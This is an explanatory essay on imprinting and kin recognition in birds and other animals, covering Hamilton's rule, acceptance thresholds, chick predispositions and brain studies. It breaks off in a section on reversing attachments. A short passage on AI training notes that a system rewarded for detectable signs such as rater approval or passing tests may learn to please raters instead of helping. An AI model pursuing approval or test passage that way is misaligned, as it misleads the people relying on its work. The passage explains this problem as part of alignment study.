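# Imprinting, Kin Recognition and Misdirected Care: How Evolution's Cues for Attachment Fail, and What That Shows About Steering Learned Values

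## What does it mean to say that evolution points an animal at its parent or its young?

In 1935 a greylag gosling hatched in the home of the zoologist Konrad Lorenz and attached herself to him. Lorenz called her Martina. *My goose child Martina* (2011), a study of Lorenz's writings, recounts that she slept in his bedroom, later mated with a gander, and flew off in 1937. Other goslings that spent their first hours with Lorenz followed him everywhere.

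Biologists call this process filial imprinting. A young animal learns an object's features through exposure and then prefers to follow that object. It is part of a wider subject, kin recognition, which covers how animals find their parents, offspring and other relatives and treat them differently from strangers. Usually a gosling follows a goose and a swallow feeds its own chicks. When recognition fails, the failure can reveal what the animal was responding to, so biologists have often caused failures on purpose. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now study the same cases because they want to direct a learner towards something with fairly crude signals, as evolution does.

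### Target, cue and misfire

The *target* is the individual that natural selection favoured attaching to or caring for, such as the mother goose for a gosling. A *cue* is a detectable feature that usually accompanies the target and triggers attachment or care. Scientific American's *Newborns Can Bond to a "Mother" from a Different Species* describes the gosling's cues as movement, which it instinctively approaches and follows, and certain features, such as a head and neck, for which it has a vague preference. An hour or two of exposure then produces a strong attachment. In the wild, a moving thing with a head and neck beside a new hatchling is nearly always its mother. A *misfire* is a case in which the cue is present without the target and the animal attaches or gives care anyway, as when goslings attached to Lorenz, who was nearby, moved, and had a head and neck. Calling this a misfire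 is not a judgement of the resulting bond.

An animal relies on cues because its genes cannot specify a particular individual. Martina inherited her genes from a long line of geese, each of which had a different mother, so her genome could not encode what one particular goose looked like. A gosling can inherit a nervous system that reacts to some sights and sounds more than others and learns from whatever it meets. The rest depends on the surroundings in which the egg hatches.

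### What selection favours

Saying that evolution "aims" a gosling at its mother is shorthand for a process of selection that nobody planned. Hatchlings differed in what they approached. Those that kept close to their mothers more often lived to breed, so the genes behind that tendency became more common. The target is whichever attachment helped hatchlings survive and breed in this way, and the gosling need not have it in mind.

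The British evolutionary theorist W. D. Hamilton wrote in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964) that natural selection should produce organisms each of which "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". Inclusive fitness is an individual's genetic success through its own offspring, plus its effects on the success of its relatives, with each effect weighted by relatedness. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* points out that only effects the individual itself causes count, so a bird's inclusive fitness does not increase when a sister prospers without its help.

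From this follows Hamilton's rule, which gives the condition under which selection favours costly help:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the reproductive cost to the helper and *b* the reproductive benefit to the recipient. *The early history of Hamiltonian-based research on kin recognition* (Holmes, 2004) defines *r*, the coefficient of relationship, as the average probability that the two share copies of the same gene variant from a recent common ancestor. It is 1/2 for parent and child and for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings, and 1/8 for first cousins. Hamilton's companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), restates the rule as a ratio. The helper must confer more than 1/*r* units of fitness for each unit it gives up, which means more than two units for a full sibling and more than eight for a first cousin.

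Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, measured all three quantities in a small British bird. Most long-tailed tit nests fail, mainly because of predators, and some birds that lose a nest late in the season feed another pair's chicks. Each extra helper raised a male fledgling's chance of joining the breeding population by 6.2 percentage points. An average brood has 8.9 fledglings, 53% of them male, so a helper adds 8.9 × 0.53 × 0.062, or about 0.292 male recruits. The average relatedness of helper to brood was 0.16, so the benefit weighted by relatedness is 0.0467. With a helper, the father of the brood also works less hard and survives better, which brings the total to 0.0479.

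Helping also lowered the helper's own chance of surviving to the next season by an estimated 0.23. A breeding pair has a 0.26 chance of producing a male recruit in a year, and a male's relatedness to the young in his nest is about 0.48, so the loss is 0.23 × 0.26 × 0.48 = 0.0287. The benefit exceeds this loss by about 67%.

The four decimal places make the result look firmer than it is. In the raw data, failed breeders that helped survived *better* than those that did not, and Hatchwell and colleagues found a cost only after allowing for differences in the birds' quality. At the bottom of their confidence interval for extra recruits (0.11), the weighted benefit would be roughly 0.019, below the cost. How much the rule explains is also disputed. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the rule's most general form holds for every case of natural selection, even those without kinship,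 which leaves room to doubt that it explains anything in particular. Here, the rule is needed only to define what counts as a gain when an animal cares for another.

### Four routes to a relative

A tit cannot directly perceive *r*, its relatedness to another tit. Hamilton saw that selection would favour animals that responded to anything correlated with relatedness, even something very simple. For example, an animal might do well merely by being more generous near home than far from it. Later biologists have sorted the possible mechanisms into four types: location, familiarity, matching and recognition genes.

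A mother that relies on location treats whatever lies in her nest or burrow as her own. This works where relatives, and only relatives, are found in that place, and parents in several species stop relying on location at about the time this ceases to be true. Mateo (2004), in *Recognition systems and biological organization*, describes a field experiment on Belding's ground squirrels, whose pups spend their first weeks underground. Mothers readily took in unrelated pups that researchers left at the burrow entrance, but only until their own litter was about 25 days old, when the young come above ground and may mix with other litters. Holmes reports that bank swallows accept foster chicks until their own are 16 or 17 days old, a day or two before the chicks begin to fly and mingle. Hamilton drew attention to two species of tern that differ in where they nest. Noddies nest in trees, where chicks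 cannot wander, and do not recognise their young at any age, while sooty terns nest on the ground and learn to recognise theirs within four days.

Features of the situation other than place can also guide an animal's care. Male dunnocks feed a brood according to how much time they had alone with the mother while she was mating. If researchers remove a male tree swallow during his mate's fertile period, the male that replaces him helps raise the brood, but if they remove him once she is incubating, the replacement gives no care and may kill the chicks. Neither bird needs to examine the young. Some biologists deny that any of this is kin recognition, because the animal is responding to a place or a memory and not to a relative. Mateo answers that they confuse the process with its outcome, since help reaches kin either way.

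Animals that have to recognize each other away from home rely on familiarity. A young animal learns the individuals around it early in life and later treats them as kin wherever it meets them. This works only if relatives are present during the learning period and non-relatives are absent. Otherwise, the animal treats an unrelated nestmate as a sibling, or a half-sibling from another nest as a stranger. *Kin recognition for incest avoidance in Damaraland mole-rats, Fukomys damarensis* separated familiarity from relatedness by pairing males and females in every combination of related or unrelated and raised together or apart. Only the females paired with unfamiliar males produced litters, and all of them did. Brothers and sisters who had never met bred about as readily as unrelated strangers.

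People show something similar. In *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues (2020) gave questionnaires to 196 people with full, half- or step-siblings. Among siblings who had lived together as children, the overall quality of the relationship did not depend on genetic relatedness, although full siblings remembered more conflict.

Matching lets an animal recognise relatives it has never met. The animal forms a template from its own smell or appearance, or from those of relatives it knows, and compares newcomers with it. This works only if resemblance tracks relatedness in the population and the animal has built its template from the right individuals. In sweat bees, for example, guards decide which bees may enter the nest. Les Greenberg bred intruders with 14 different degrees of relatedness to guards that had never met them, and the share that the guards admitted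 rose almost in proportion to relatedness. The bees' odour is heritable, but the guards had to learn which odours belonged to their own nest.

The evidence in primates is patchier. *Mandrill mothers associate with infants who look like their own offspring* makes a case for matching, while *Multiple mechanisms for inbreeding avoidance used simultaneously in a wild ape* found that familiarity and age predicted which gorillas mated and that matching did not. For a study of people, *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* (Giang, Bell and Buchner, 2012) blended 58 students' faces into photographs of strangers. Independent judges thought the students and the blends were more closely related than real parents and children. Even so, the students didn't cooperate more with faces that resembled their own or like them more. Earlier experiments had found more trust in such faces, but the most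 reliable results came from a task in which people chose between versions of one face that differed only in resemblance.

Recognition genes would let an animal recognise others without learning. Hamilton imagined a "supergene" that gives its carrier a visible feature, makes the carrier notice that feature in others, and makes it treat them well. Fire ants have something close to a hostile version of this, in which workers with a certain gene variant kill queens that lack it. But this method identifies animals that share the gene, which may not be kin. The larvae of one sea squirt species fuse with neighbours that share a particular tissue-compatibility gene and reject those that do not, even if they are kin.

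Genetic tags must also stay varied if they are to distinguish kin. But animals with a common tag meet more helpers who match them, so common tags should spread until every animal has the same one, a problem biologists call Crozier's paradox. *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition* argues that repeated encounters can keep rare tags in the population. Even so, most research has concerned familiarity and matching. Both, like location, depend on regularities in the animal's surroundings that its genes do not encode and cannot guarantee.

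### When is it worth accepting?

Because no cue is perfect, an animal can make two kinds of error. It makes an acceptance error when it accepts an individual that is not the target, and a rejection error when it rejects the target. A misfire is an acceptance error. How many misfires should we expect from an animal that selection has shaped well?

Suppose a parent finds a chick in its nest. Let *q* be the probability that a chick found there is its own, *G* the gain from accepting a true target compared with refusing it, and *L* the loss from accepting a false one. Accepting brings *G* with probability *q* and costs *L* with probability 1 − *q*, so it is worthwhile when

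*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*

Collecting the terms in *q* gives *q*(*G* + *L*) > *L*, and the break-even point is

*q* = *L*/(*G* + *L*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a parent gains *G* = 10 by accepting a chick of its own and loses *L* = 4 by accepting another's. It breaks even when 4/14, or about 0.29, of the chicks it accepts are its own. If three in ten are its own, accepting each one yields 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2 on average, compared with 0 for refusing, so the parent should accept even though most of the chicks are not its own. At two in ten, the average is −1.2 and it should refuse.

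Selection does the equivalent of this sum over generations, without any bird calculating it, by removing animals whose habits of acceptance bring them less reproductive success than their rivals'. *The action component of recognition systems* (Liebert and Starks, 2004) reviews a more general version by the biologist H. K. Reeve, in which cues vary by degree and the animal accepts anything whose difference from its template falls below a threshold. If own and foreign cues overlap, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* simulated this trade-off for birds that are tricked into raising the young of other species. With a looser threshold, the hosts threw out fewer of their own eggs but kept more of the parasite's.

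Real animals shift in the direction the rule predicts. A female moorhen that has not begun to lay destroys any egg in her nest, since none can be hers and *q* is zero. Once she starts laying, she becomes more tolerant. Honeybee guards become less strict as nectar becomes plentiful and robbing declines, until they admit every bee. In northern fur seals, a mother back from the sea must find her pup among hundreds or thousands of others. Mothers and pups know each other's calls, but pups respond to the wrong adult more often than mothers respond to the wrong pup. A hungry pup has much to gain from any female that will feed it, while a mother that feeds another female's pup wastes her milk.

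Liebert and Starks add that where strangers almost never turn up, the best policy may be to accept everyone, and that this explains why researchers can so easily swap young between nests. An animal that accepts everyone may still be able to tell its own young from others. When Holmes put unfamiliar 15-day-old pups into the nest boxes of captive ground squirrels, the mothers spent longer investigating them than they did their own pups, but still reared them to weaning.

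The simple rule treats each encounter as separate, ignores the time and effort of checking, and assumes that refusing is safe, even though a gosling that follows nobody will probably die. In the field, biologists seldom know *q*, *G* or *L* well enough to calculate a break-even point, so they can usually predict only which way a threshold should move.

A misfire does not by itself prove that a rule is badly designed. Many long-tailed tit helpers feed unrelated chicks and gain nothing by it. Hatchwell and colleagues included those birds in the average relatedness of 0.16, and their central estimate still showed a net genetic gain from helping. To show that a rule is badly designed, one would have to name another rule the animal could have had and show that it would have done better over the usual run of encounters. A gosling that refused to follow anything without feathers would not have followed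 Lorenz. But zoologists have been present at very few goose hatchings, and a more selective gosling might sometimes have rejected its mother.

Some misfires do indicate a rule that has become harmful on balance. Brown-headed cowbirds, which lay in other birds' nests, have spread into recently fragmented forests, where the local species may not have had time to evolve a response. In those forests *q* has fallen, and the old habit of accepting the eggs in the nest may now do more harm than good. To distinguish this case from the tits', we need to know how often the cue is right and how much harm each kind of error does, not just how many misfires occur.

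### Reward, training and alignment

The people who build AI systems face a related difficulty. They train a modern system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The system is a large network of adjustable numbers. When it produces an answer or an action, a scoring procedure assigns that output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The trainer may want honest, useful help, but the scoring procedure can register only detectable signs of it, such as a rater's approval or a program that passes its tests. The trainer also does not choose the concepts that the network forms from the data. If being helpful and pleasing the rater coincide throughout training, the reward fits both equally well, and the system may come to pursue either. Getting AI systems to pursue what people intend is called the alignment problem.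 Some alignment researchers see a warning in the gosling that followed Lorenz, while others are more impressed by all the goslings that follow a goose.

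## How does a newly hatched bird choose what to follow?

A gosling that follows its mother has approached her rather than something else near the nest, and has learned what she looks like, so that it will later prefer her to other geese. In the wild, the approach and the learning happen more or less together, but experiments on domestic chicks since the 1980s have separated them. A chick has some rough preferences before it has seen anything, though it needs time, and even some sleep, to learn a particular object well.

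### From Spalding to Lorenz

People have known for centuries that hatchlings will follow a human. Chamberlain, Kacelnik and colleagues, in *A systematic review of methodologies for studying behavioral imprinting*, trace the observation to Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516). The first scientific account was Douglas Spalding's *Instinct, with Original Observations on Young Animals* (1873). Spalding wanted to know what a chick can do without experience. He put hoods on chicks that were still breaking out of the shell, before they had opened their eyes, and took the hoods off one to three days later. Within a quarter of an hour the chicks were pecking accurately at insects. But Spalding reported that chicks would follow "any moving object", and that by sight alone they followed a hen no more readily than a duck or a person.

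Their hearing was more selective. Spalding hatched other chicks in a dark bag, kept them there for a day or two, and then set them down nine or ten feet from a box that hid a hen and her brood. When the hen called, all nine chicks he tested headed through the grass toward the box, though they could barely stand. He concluded that chicks had a general urge to follow and that the mother's call directed it toward the right animal.

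Oskar Heinroth, Lorenz's mentor, later studied the behaviour in young waterfowl, and Lorenz proposed a theory of it in a 1935 paper. Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen (2023), in *A new foundation for the study of bird behaviour*, credit that paper with founding ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. Lorenz called the process *Prägung*, German for stamping or minting, and translated it as "imprinting" in an English summary, *The Companion in the Bird's World* (1937). He argued that, unlike ordinary learning by association, imprinting was "totally irreversible" and happened only in a short period of life, which lasted a few hours in the partridge. He also argued that the bird could learn the object of a behaviour without performing the behaviour successfully.

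The last claim was too strong, since long exposure to a second object can reverse a chick's preference. Biologists also now count imprinting as learning, which Lorenz was reluctant to do. But they have kept much of his description. Chamberlain and colleagues define imprinting as learning without reward, often during a sensitive period early in life.

### The first moving object

When Lorenz shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in medicine, the Karolinska Institute, which awards the prize, told the press that a newborn duckling will follow the first moving object it sees, "whether it is the mother, a cardboard box ...". Many people know only this version of imprinting. It is partly true, because chicks in laboratories do become attached to boxes, plastic cylinders and shapes on computer screens.

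Hatchlings do not accept just anything, though, and one look is not always enough. Lorenz reported that curlews hatched in an incubator did nothing but flee from their keeper, even though he was the only living creature they had ever seen. Domestic chicks are less selective, but they too approach some things more readily than others on first sight. They also vary in how fast they learn. After a short exposure to an object, some chicks strongly prefer it, while others behave as if they had never seen it.

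McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, reviews the evidence for the two-process theory, which is consistent with both facts. In the first process, *predispositions*, which are unlearned tendencies to approach certain stimuli such as a head and neck, bring the chick close to something that is probably an animal. In the second, the chick learns to prefer that object, even over others that its predispositions favor equally. The predispositions only bias what the chick approaches, so a chick that meets only a red box can still imprint on it.

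Most of the evidence comes from one species in artificial conditions. Chamberlain and colleagues sorted 192 imprinting experiments and found that 49 of the 68 on chickens and their relatives used the domestic chicken. Of the 93 experiments on filial imprinting in any animal, only 17 gave the young a live animal to imprint on. Chicks are easy to hatch in the dark and boxes are easy to standardise, but wild goslings may not imprint in the same way.

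### What a chick prefers before it has learned anything

To study predispositions, experimenters hatch chicks in complete darkness so that the objects in the choice test are the first things the chicks see. Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019), in *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, used this method to repeat a classic experiment. Each chick stood in a running wheel in the middle of a corridor, with a stuffed hen turning slowly on a platform at one end and a box turning at the other. The box was covered with jumbled pieces of a second stuffed hen, so the two objects had similar colours and textures and differed mainly in how the parts were arranged. Over half an hour, 10 of the 12 chicks ran further towards the whole hen than towards the box, and on average 62.6% of a chick's running was towards the hen.

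The whole hen has many features that the jumble lacks. In the original work, published in 1988, Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn tested which ones matter. Their chicks showed no preference between a whole stuffed fowl and a fowl's head mounted on a box. Nor did they prefer the whole fowl to one with its large parts in the wrong places, so long as the head and neck were intact. Johnson and Horn concluded that chicks were responding to the head and neck. Rosa-Salva and colleagues pointed out that this evidence was mostly indirect, because it relied on chicks failing to choose between two objects. They tested the idea more directly with two stuffed mallards, covering the wings of one and the head of the other with cardboard. Ten of 11 chicks ran further towards the duck with the visible head, and on average 66.4% of the chicks' running was towards it. So a visible head does attract chicks, even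 when it is a duck's.

Johnson and Horn's 1988 chicks approached a stuffed polecat, which is a predator, as readily as a stuffed fowl. Nobody had tested whether the polecat's head was the reason, although people often cite the result as evidence that chicks will go to any face, not just a bird's. When Rosa-Salva and colleagues offered 14 chicks a polecat with its head visible and another with its head covered, seven preferred each, and the average share was 50.2%. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result, which was for the whole polecat. Perhaps the head both attracts and frightens chicks, so that the two effects cancel, but with 14 chicks and no difference to explain, this is only a guess.

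The preference for the fowl also has to be triggered. McCabe describes how chicks left undisturbed in a dark incubator do not develop it, but chicks taken out and put in a running wheel for a while do. Rosa-Salva and colleagues used bursts of music for the same purpose. Neither handling nor music shows a chick what a hen looks like, so the chick cannot be learning the preference from them. One suggestion is that mild stress is the trigger. A chick on its own is probably under some stress, and it would benefit from approaching the nearest thing with a face, provided that this is more likely to be a chicken than a predator.

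Chicks are also drawn to movement, and to some kinds more than others. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) isolated a hen's gait from her shape. They filmed a walking hen, marked 13 points on her body, and showed chicks only those points, as moving lights on a black screen. People who watch such a display see an animal walking. The 765 chicks had spent half an hour on a treadmill in the dark, and each then had six minutes to choose between two displays. They preferred the walking hen to the same dots drifting at random, and to a frozen frame of the dots rotating like a solid object.

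The chicks did not, however, prefer the hen to a "scrambled hen", in which each dot kept its own movement but started from the wrong place. They also did not prefer the hen to a walking cat, and they chose the cat over random or rigid movement. In all the attractive displays, some dots kept a fixed distance from each other while others did not, as happens when a body has joints. Chicks seem to be drawn to the movement of vertebrates in general. Vallortigara and colleagues argued that this is good enough, since a new hatchling is far more likely to meet a hen than a cat.

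Things that speed up and slow down also look alive, at least to people. Versace, Ragusa and Vallortigara (2019), in *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks*, showed chicks two red discs crossing two screens. One moved at a constant 4.64 centimetres per second. The other had the same average speed, but crossed the first and last thirds of the screen at 3.37 centimetres per second and the middle third at 19.64. Within a day of hatching, 88 chicks from three breeds directed 59.0% of their running towards the disc that changed speed. Another 51 chicks, kept in the dark until three days after hatching, showed no preference, at 48.9%. The older chicks ran more than the younger ones, so they had not lost interest in the screens. They had also seen nothing before the test that could have put them off, so this predisposition seems to fade by itself as the chick matures.

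A preference for animals is not enough to lead a chick to its mother, because its siblings hatch at about the same time and also walk, change speed and have heads. Rosa-Salva and colleagues found that chicks preferred a stuffed chick to a jumbled one by about the same margin as they preferred a stuffed hen to a jumbled one. Chicks also imprint on their siblings, which helps keep a brood together, but a sibling provides little warmth or protection.

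Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, therefore looked for cues that mark adults. They confirmed from photographs of wild red junglefowl that hens, which are larger than their young, also have darker and redder heads. They then gave chicks a choice between one large square and five small ones with the same total area. When all the squares were red, chicks spent 66.6% of their choice time near the large one. When all were yellow, they spent 48.1% there, and more than a third of the chicks approached neither side. Chicks spent 85.0% of their choice time near a large red square when the small ones were yellow, but only 27.5% near a large yellow square when the small ones were red. Colour therefore influenced the chicks more than size, and they responded most strongly when the two adult features were combined.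 However, the choices differed in the number of squares as well as their size, and a monitor only approximates the colours of a real hen.

One reported preference, for slowly moving objects, has not held up. An earlier study found that chicks that saw both slowly and quickly rotating objects came to prefer the slow ones, supposedly because slow objects are easier to learn. Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, tried to repeat this by giving chicks five days with two screens. One screen showed an object turning once every 5 seconds, and the other showed the same object turning once every 1.25 seconds. With a blue cube, the chicks spent 55% of their time near the fast version, not reliably different from half. With a more complicated shape, they spent 58% near the fast version, a small but consistent preference. Lemaire then lowered the frame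 rate to match the earlier study, and the chicks preferred fast rotation with both shapes. They did not prefer the slow object in any of the experiments. Five days is also long enough for a chick to learn a lot, so neither study measured an unlearned preference alone.

Most of these preferences are modest. A chick that does 62.6% of its running toward a hen still does the rest toward a box covered in scraps. But a real hen has all the attractive features together, as well as a call, and beside a new nest the probability that the thing accepted is the target (*q*) is already high. A rough set of preferences is therefore enough to put most chicks next to the right animal, where learning can start.

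### What learning adds

Researchers measure what a chick has learned with a *preference score*. They expose the chick to one object, which they call training, and later place it between that object and an unfamiliar one. The score is

preference score = 100 × approach to the familiar object / approach to both objects

A chick that runs 8 metres towards the familiar object and 2 metres towards the other scores 80, because 80% of its running was towards the familiar object. A chick with no preference scores 50. The score reflects learning only if chicks that have seen neither object find the two about equally attractive. Many experiments use a red box and a blue cylinder, both rotating and lit from inside, because chicks imprint on them about equally well.

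Chicks can learn to prefer these objects quickly. McCabe reports that 15 minutes of training produces a preference that lasts at least two days, and that an hour produces roughly the same average score. But the extra time strengthens the attachment in a way that a simple choice test does not detect. Experimenters trained chicks for 15 or 60 minutes while playing them a hen's call, which makes visual imprinting more effective. The next day they showed half of the chicks the other object, in silence, and then tested them all. Seeing the second object weakened the preference for the first, but less so in chicks that had been trained for 60 minutes.

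A red box and a blue cylinder are also very easy to tell apart, while a chick among several hens has a harder task. After four 50-minute sessions with a stuffed jungle fowl, chicks preferred that bird to another stuffed fowl with similar plumage. They had more than three hours to learn from a bird in a fixed pose, whereas a live hen's appearance changes as she turns round, sits down, walks into shade and ruffles her feathers.

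Early in imprinting, chicks seem to go through a stage of preferring something slightly different from what they have just learned. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes an experiment in which chicks first saw either a red or a yellow object and could then press a pedal to see one colour or the other. After 15 minutes with the first colour, they worked to see the new one. After 30 minutes this tendency was weaker, and after an hour they chose the familiar colour. The biologist Patrick Bateson proposed that familiarity and slight novelty both become more attractive during training, but at different rates, so that slight novelty is more attractive for a while.

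The novelty probably has to be slight, which would explain why 15 minutes with a box still creates a lasting preference for the box. A cylinder of another colour differs from the box in both shape and colour, and a chick may treat it as a different object altogether. The timing of the tests probably matters too, since chicks showed their preference for the box a day or more after training.

For a chick beside its mother, something slightly new is usually another view of her. A chick that gets used to her left side and then goes to look at her back collects several views of one animal, but it must also connect them. In another experiment, chicks saw the side and the back of a model hen, either in quick alternation or with long gaps between them. Those that saw quick alternation later took longer to learn to tell the two views apart. Apparently they had grouped the views together, as a chick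 should when two sights keep replacing each other in the same place.

The learned template can be fairly abstract. Ducklings that had spent about half an hour with a pair of matching objects later preferred a new matching pair to a new mismatched pair, while ducklings that had imprinted on a mismatched pair preferred the new mismatched pair. Both groups had learned the relation between the two objects, as well as or instead of what the objects looked like. Such a template would help a duckling recognise its mother in poor light or from an unfamiliar angle.

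A chick's learning is not yet secure when training stops. In an experiment that McCabe reviews, chicks spent two separate hours watching a rotating red box. One group then rested in the dark from the fifth to the eleventh hour after training began. After a further test, the wheel they stood in turned for one minute at a random moment in every half-hour for six hours, which prevented long sleep. The other group had the disturbance first and the rest second, so both groups had the same amount of rest. At the end, the chicks that had rested first had a mean preference score of 84.8, while those that had rested second scored 56.2 and showed no reliable sign of having imprinted.

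The standard errors were large, at 10.1 and 6.2 points, and a later experiment found a smaller effect. In that study, the experimenters trained each chick on whichever of two objects it had initially liked less, so that a high score could come only from learning. The mean score rose from 39.8 before training to 73.0 after it. After six hours of disturbance, the mean fell to 64.1 in the control chicks but was 73.2 in chicks that had received a very weak electric current through the skull during the first three of those hours. The size of the sleep effect is therefore uncertain, but both experiments indicate that a chick must consolidate its memory of the object in the hours after first seeing it.

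### Separating the two processes in the brain

A region of the chick's forebrain called the intermediate and medial mesopallium, or IMM, stores information about an imprinted object. If experimenters remove it from both sides of the brain before training, the chick does not imprint on a box or cylinder, though it still sees and moves normally as far as anyone can tell.

In the earlier of his two reviews, McCabe describes a pattern that researchers noticed when they looked back over several experiments of this kind. The lesions were very effective at eliminating preferences for artificial objects, but if chicks had trained with a stuffed jungle fowl, the lesions only partly removed their preference for it. If attachment depended wholly on learning in the IMM, the lesions should have removed both preferences equally. Some of the fowl's attraction evidently did not depend on the chick's having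 learned about that fowl. This observation led researchers to test untrained chicks from dark incubators, and they discovered the predisposition for heads and necks.

Two processes explain the difference. A chick trained with a box approaches it only because it has learned to, so losing the IMM removes the whole preference. A chick trained with a fowl has two reasons to approach it, and the lesion removes only one. Consistent with this, chicks without an IMM cannot tell a familiar stuffed fowl from an unfamiliar one, even after the four 50-minute sessions that are enough for an intact chick. Such a chick would presumably still be drawn to hens, but it could not pick out its mother.

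Similarly, a nerve poison called DSP4 impairs imprinting at a dose that leaves the predisposition for the fowl intact. In both findings, the predisposition survives when learning fails. A complete separation would also require evidence that learning survives when a predisposition is absent. The nearest evidence comes from Versace and colleagues, who found that by the third day after hatching, chicks reared in the dark had lost their preference for objects that change speed. Such chicks can still imprint at that age, so learning does not seem to need this predisposition.

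Lesions show that a chick needs the IMM to imprint, but they do not prove that the memory is stored there, since the region might only pass information to another part of the brain. In one experiment, researchers stimulated the IMM with electrical pulses for a total of five hours, at either 1.5 or 4.5 pulses per second, and then showed the chicks lights flashing at those two rates. The chicks approached the light that matched the rate at which they had been stimulated. Stimulating two other visual areas in the forebrain had no such effect. Activity in the IMM was therefore enough to create a preference for something the chicks had never seen.

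Other researchers have looked for traces of normal learning there. This is harder than it sounds. Suppose that some measurement in the IMM is higher in chicks with higher preference scores. Training may have raised it, or it may have been higher all along in the chicks that learn well. McCabe explains how to tell the difference. Let *V* be the variance of the measurement among trained chicks, *ρ* its correlation with the preference score, and *R* the variance that the correlation leaves unexplained. Then

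*V* = *ρ*²*V* + *R*

If training produced the association, it added new variation, so *R* should be about equal to the variance among untrained chicks. If the association existed before training, it accounts for some of the original variation, so *R* should be smaller than the variance among untrained chicks.

Suppose untrained chicks have a variance of 10. If trained chicks have a variance of 16 and *ρ*² is 0.375, the correlation explains 6 and leaves 10, the same as in untrained chicks, which is what learning would produce. If trained chicks have a variance of 10 and *ρ*² is 0.4, the correlation explains 4 and leaves only 6, less than in untrained chicks, so the measurement probably just distinguished good learners from bad ones.

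Researchers have applied this test to Fos, a protein that marks recently active nerve cells. After an hour of training, chicks with higher preference scores had more Fos-marked cells in the IMM. The cell counts varied more among trained chicks than among untrained ones, and the variance left after accounting for the correlation with preference score was not significantly lower than in untrained chicks, so the change in Fos seems to result from learning. Other molecules in the IMM fit the second pattern and mark chicks that were already likely to learn well before training.

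If the right side of the IMM is left intact for some hours after training, the chick can still recognise the object after losing the whole IMM. Another region, whose location is still unknown, must therefore also support recognition.

### Why learn what a mother looks like?

Chicks hatch with preferences for faces, walking movements and the colour red. A detailed inborn picture of a hen would have kept them from imprinting on red boxes or people, but there are several possible reasons why natural selection didn't produce one.

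The simplest reason a chick has no detailed inborn picture of its mother is that genes cannot encode the appearance of one particular hen, so the chick would still have to learn her features. Once it can learn to tell individuals apart, an inborn picture adds little, because learning supplies the same details. McCabe adds that there may be a limit to how precisely a brain can specify an image as it develops without visual input. Too precise a preference could also do harm, because a chick whose mother is missing is better off with another adult than with nobody.

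*Imprint Enabled Evolution* (2025), a preprint, offers a different kind of reason, based on how species change. If every chick in a population recognised its mother by a fixed inborn template, a hen with a mutation for darker feathers would be better hidden from predators, but her chicks would not recognise her and would wander off. For the new colour to spread, a second mutation would have to alter the template at about the same time, which is very unlikely. Chicks that learn their mother's appearance after hatching would learn the darker colour, so it could spread without a second mutation.

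The preprint puts this argument into an algebraic model, in which a "difference penalty" represents the social disadvantage of looking unusual. A new trait can spread only if its practical advantage exceeds this penalty. With made-up numbers, a trait that improves reproductive success by 5% will die out if the penalty is 8%, but will spread if learning reduces the penalty to 2%. Species that imprint should therefore be able to evolve new shapes and colours that the penalty would prevent from spreading in other species.

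This hypothesis is interesting but unproven. The model shows that imprinting could make new traits easier to evolve, not that imprinting exists for that reason. The advantages to the individual chick may be enough to explain it. A benefit to a whole lineage over many generations is also a weak explanation for a habit that puts each chick at immediate risk of following the wrong thing.

The argument also has a gap. The dark hen's own chicks will accept her because they grew up looking at her. But the males that might mate with her grew up with ordinary mothers and nestmates, so their learned templates should make them less likely to choose her, just as an inborn template would. The preference for slight novelty may help. Young male Japanese quail prefer females that look slightly different from the birds they grew up with, and quail of both sexes have preferred first cousins to nestmates.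 A small change in appearance might therefore not hurt her chances of mating, and might even improve them, though a large change would probably still hurt them.

The unlearned preferences would also limit some changes in appearance. A hen with a pale yellow head would presumably attract new hatchlings less, whatever they later learned about her. If the hypothesis is right, the effect should be stronger in species whose young are more selective about what they follow, such as the curlews that would only flee from their keeper. One way to test this would be to compare how much appearance has changed in more and less selective groups of birds, though these groups are bound to differ in many other ways.

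## Can an attachment to the wrong object be corrected later?

Chicks that have imprinted on one object can switch to a new one, which contradicts Lorenz's claim that imprinting is irreversible. If he were right, a gosling that had learned a zoologist as its parent would stay misimprinted, however many geese it met afterwards. (*Misimprinting* means learning the wrong individual as one's parent, young or species.) Some early attachments do, however, survive years of contrary experience, and others disappear from an animal's behaviour and later return.

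Bolhuis (1991), in *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting*, distinguishes two versions of Lorenz's claim. In the strong version, an animal that has become attached to one object never directs its social behaviour towards another. In the weak version, it may do so, but it does not forget what it learned about the first. An early attachment can therefore have three outcomes. It is *overwritten* if the animal comes to prefer something else and the old preference does not return. It is *dormant* if the preference disappears but later returns. It is *lasting* if the animal keeps its preference despite long experience with an alternative. Calling an attachment overwritten is always provisional, because the old preference might have returned after the experiment ended.

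### When a chick meets a second object

In the 1960s Salzen and Meyer hung a coloured ball in each chick's cage for three days, and the chicks came to prefer it to a ball of another colour. After three days with the other ball instead, they preferred that one. This refutes the strong version of Lorenz's claim, and the second attachment seemed to have erased the first. But when Cherfas and Scott repeated the experiment in 1981 and then kept the chicks alone for three days, the preference for the first ball came back.

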